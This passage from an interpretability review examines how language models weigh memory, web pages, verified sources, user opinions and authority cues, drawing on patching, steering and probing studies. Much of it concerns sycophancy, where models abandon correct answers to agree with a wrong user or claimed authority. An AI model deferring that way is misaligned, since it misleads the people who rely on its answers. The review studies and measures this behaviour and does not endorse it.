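*Patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model answers "six" without the web page and "five" with it. If copying the layer 20 activation from the run with the page into the run without it changes the answer to "five", that activation carries enough of the page's influence to determine the answer.

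Adding a direction to a model's activations and removing it can give opposite impressions of its importance. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma-2 model to agree with users out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. Adding a few directions to neutral runs reproduced 86%, 98% and 40% of the respective changes in behaviour. Removing the same directions from the sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of blanking out the whole layer. The directions could produce the behaviour, but the model could also produce it without them.

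### Why a readable signal need not control the answer

Suppose a heater runs on half of all days and warms a room by 2 degrees. The weather moves the indoor and outdoor temperatures up and down together, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees each and a correlation of 0.9. Guessing whether the heater is on from the indoor temperature alone gives the right answer 69% of the time. Subtracting nine-tenths of the outdoor temperature from the indoor temperature removes most of the weather's effect and raises this to 87%. The outdoor temperature is therefore very useful for detecting the heater, even though lowering it would not warm the room.

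A good probe can likewise depend on activations that only cancel noise. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions, from one that corrects for such noise to the plain difference between averages. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, keeping side effects on unrelated text equal. They report that the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

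A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, a concern that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) traces back to 2019. Or the signal may be real but have little effect where the researchers change it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found a direction that distinguished authoritative from doubtful claims almost perfectly, even when they fitted it on questions about states and tested it on questions about countries. Changing the signal at any single layer had almost no effect on the answer. The model may still use the signal, because in another task they needed changes at eight layers to get a large effect.

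The methods can also give conflicting results. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of grammar, found that steering along a probe's direction changed nothing, but patching whole activations changed the answer at particular layers.

### Memory against the prompt

Early work looked for individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yu and colleagues (2023) and Ortu and colleagues (2024) identified heads that promote either the answer in the prompt or the remembered one, but had only limited control over which one the model chose. Jin and colleagues (2024) had more success by switching off sets of heads. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) then found that "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles when the conflict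 changes slightly.

Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow an instruction either to answer from a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", or to ignore it. They then removed the instruction and set the value along one direction at layer 16. The model gave both required answers on 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the instructions. The same direction also worked in the version without this training.

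Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without training the model to switch. They averaged the activations for questions alone and for the same questions after a passage with a false answer, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference made four models rely more on memory, and subtracting it made them rely more on the passage. On one dataset, the share of answers from memory rose from 33% to 81% in Gemma-2-9B and from 47% to 55% in Qwen3-8B. The direction computed for Llama-3.1-8B on this dataset also worked on four others, though the gain in answers from memory ranged from 3 to 68 percentage points.

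A direction from a random split of the data had almost no effect. In a more demanding control, the researchers replaced the false passage with one that agreed with the model or was irrelevant. The table shows how much each direction raised the share of answers from memory, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Direction from false passages | Direction from agreeing passages | Direction from irrelevant passages |
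|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |

Lou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the direction captures more than general sensitivity to context, but the control directions still produced 27% to 82% of the gain. All three directions were also similar (cosines of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means parallel), so much of the direction may represent the presence of a passage. The evidence for a signal specific to conflict is stronger for steering towards the passage, where the control directions had much less effect on three of the four datasets.

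Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, from 100% to between 81% and 98%, even though memory was already supplying the right answer. The researchers call the direction a useful control axis, but not a complete mechanism.

These experiments compare memory with the prompt as a whole. A direction that makes the model rely less on the prompt could reduce the influence of both a user and a web page without showing how the model chooses between them.

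### A verified source and an expert user

Kumar and Chopra compared two sources within the prompt. They gave eight models trivia questions with two options and a note endorsing the wrong one. The note either attributed that answer to "the verified source" or described the user as a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of it.

The verified source flipped between 45% and 88% of initially correct answers in seven of the models, and Grok-4.20 had the highest rate. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, at 0.6%. Most models followed the source more than the user. In Grok, the source's note raised the share of wrong answers by 80 percentage points, while the user's note raised it by 1. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Like other flip rates, these don't show whether the models trusted verified sources too much.

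The researchers fitted one direction to the source's note and another to the user's. The two were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.995, but removing one had a very different effect from removing the other. The table shows the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When the source endorses it | When the user endorses it |
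|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

If agreement depended only on what the two directions share, removing either one should have reduced agreement with both. The results differ most from this prediction in GPT-OSS, where the directions were only about 6 degrees apart. Removing the source direction eliminated about 90% of the length of the average shift caused by the user's note, but the model still followed the user.

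The separation in OLMo-3.1 was partly one-sided, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. The separation was clearer at an earlier layer. In a held-out test at that layer, the model agreed with a wrong user 57% of the time with the source direction removed and 30% of the time with the user direction removed.

Removing a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero rather than to the value it would have had without the note, so removal may also delete unrelated information. Kumar and Chopra therefore built a separate "attribution patch". They averaged the activations over the words of the note, subtracted the user average from the source average, and removed the part that the two notes had in common. They then added or subtracted the result without changing the prompt.

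Shifting the signal from source to user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two notes, and shifting it the other way raised agreement with the user. The results held across the same three models, three wordings, two positions and five neighbouring layers. Patching randomly chosen words had almost no effect.

The patch is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than the removals are. In one wording, the speaker is either "a verified expert source" or "the user", so credibility changes along with identity. A single scale of trust, with verified sources near the top and users lower down, would produce the same result. It doesn't explain as easily why removing one direction leaves agreement with the other speaker largely intact.

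Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two directions share a large component that represents an endorsement, and that a small remainder produces the effect specific to each speaker. They present this as an interpretation because they didn't isolate the shared component. To support it, they added a direction fitted to source endorsements while a user repeatedly pressed a false claim. GPT-OSS gave in 91% of the time, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5 gave in 63% of the time, up from 45%. But these were the strongest results among several settings. Adding the direction at a lower strength at the same layer of GPT-OSS reduced the rate to 24%. In a published example at the higher strength, the model's later replies degenerate into repetitive loops, which the judge counted as giving in.

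Two of the open models don't fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's ordinary assistant persona reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction did, so the researchers left OLMo-2 out of their causal claim. Gemma-4 often followed the verified source, but the direction the researchers found mainly tracked whether an endorsement was present. Removing it lowered agreement only from 58.7% to 55.8%.

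### Degrees of authority

A common stage might also represent a claim's authority, regardless of its topic. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*) gave three models medical questions with a wrong hint attributed to someone at one of four ranks, from first-year student to board-certified physician. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Hints from lower ranks reduced accuracy less.

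For each question, the researchers subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint, at the layer where the hinted answer overtook the correct one. Adding this difference to the activation in the run without a hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than adding a random direction. The researchers conclude there is no general "trust more" direction.

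The test can't establish whether one internal mechanism weighs all sources. If h₀ is the activation without the hint and h₁ the activation with it, the edited activation is h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) = h₁. The edit therefore only patches in the activation from the run with the hint, at a layer where the model has already switched to a particular option. Averaging the differences over questions with different wrong options largely cancels the information about which option the model switched to, and a general signal may have acted at an earlier layer.

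Joswin and colleagues also describe the correct answer as erased, because a probe trained on runs without hints no longer detects it. But the probe may have learned to detect only the answer the model is about to give. In one of their examples, the model reasons correctly about a diabetic patient both with and without the hint, but with the hint it picks the physician's option, which contradicts that reasoning.

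An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), found that models followed users' wrong opinions regardless of claimed expertise and did not represent that expertise internally. The results may disagree because the earlier prompts put the opinion before the question and had users describe their own expertise, while the medical hints came after the question and cited someone else.

Shih and colleagues provide better evidence for a general signal. They told models something false about a familiar colour, either as a definite fact ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. They also varied the source's credibility, the evidence cited and the number of people who agreed. A direction fitted to any one of these cues also changed the model's response to the others, as we would expect if the model weighed them all on a common scale of authority.

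They then swapped the values along the authority direction between matching prompts with high and low authority. They report that this reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Each figure is the sum of the results of two swaps, one in each direction, so a complete exchange would score 200%. On average, a single swap reproduced 34%, 28% and 15%. Qwen was the only model in which the effect was far larger than with every set of control directions.

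The signal also depended on the task. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction from the colour questions scored 9% on the same scale, compared with 57% for a direction fitted to the new task. But when the researchers inserted values from the colour questions along the new task's direction, the score was 68%. Average values worked about as well as individual ones, so the values may represent little more than "high" or "low".

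### Separate inputs, shared output

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* provides the clearest evidence of a shared stage. It compares three versions of each multiple-choice question: a plain one, one in which the user endorses a wrong option, and one in which the letters of two options are swapped. The second and third versions both change the letter the model gives, but only the second includes an opinion.

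They patched the final token's activation from the plain version into each of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, after a swap, this restored the original letter only from layer 17 onwards. With the user's opinion, patching began to restore the letter around layer 12. The opinion therefore entered the computation before the model retrieved its answer.

Individual attention heads showed the same division. From layer 17 onward, the heads that mattered for the opinion also mattered for the swapped letters (a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.26 in earlier layers). Switching off a small set of early "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy but barely affected accuracy on plain questions. The effect of a bare "Are you sure?" depended on a different set of heads. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion's effect was spread over more heads.

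This arrangement, in which separate signals feed a shared process of answer retrieval, fits the evidence better than one mechanism for everything or a complete mechanism for each source. It explains how removing a user direction can leave deference to a verified source intact. It is also compatible with a direction that shifts the model between memory and the prompt, which could act on what the prompt's sources have in common. Llama-3.1-8B selects between memory and the prompt at layers 12 to 16, about where the user's opinion enters. Researchers could test the connection by switching off the opinion heads and measuring whether web pages and verified sources also lose influence.

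The shared process may retrieve the answer that earlier signals support most, with each source's influence already set, without comparing the sources' reliabilities. Memory may also be more than one input. Pham (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied models that had learned contradictory facts in training and found no universal circuit for resolving the conflict.

Evidence about instructions is more limited. MemoTrap, one of the datasets Lou and colleagues used, instructs the model to end a well-known phrase in an unfamiliar way. Steering Llama towards the prompt raised the share of answers that followed this instruction from 30% to 53%. On IFEval, a broader test of following instructions, steering improved the four models' scores by only 1.3 to 4.3 points. In both tests, the instructions conflict with the model's own habits, not with another person's instructions. When a system prompt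 and a user did conflict, probes trained on one category of instruction were poor at predicting which one the model would follow in other categories.
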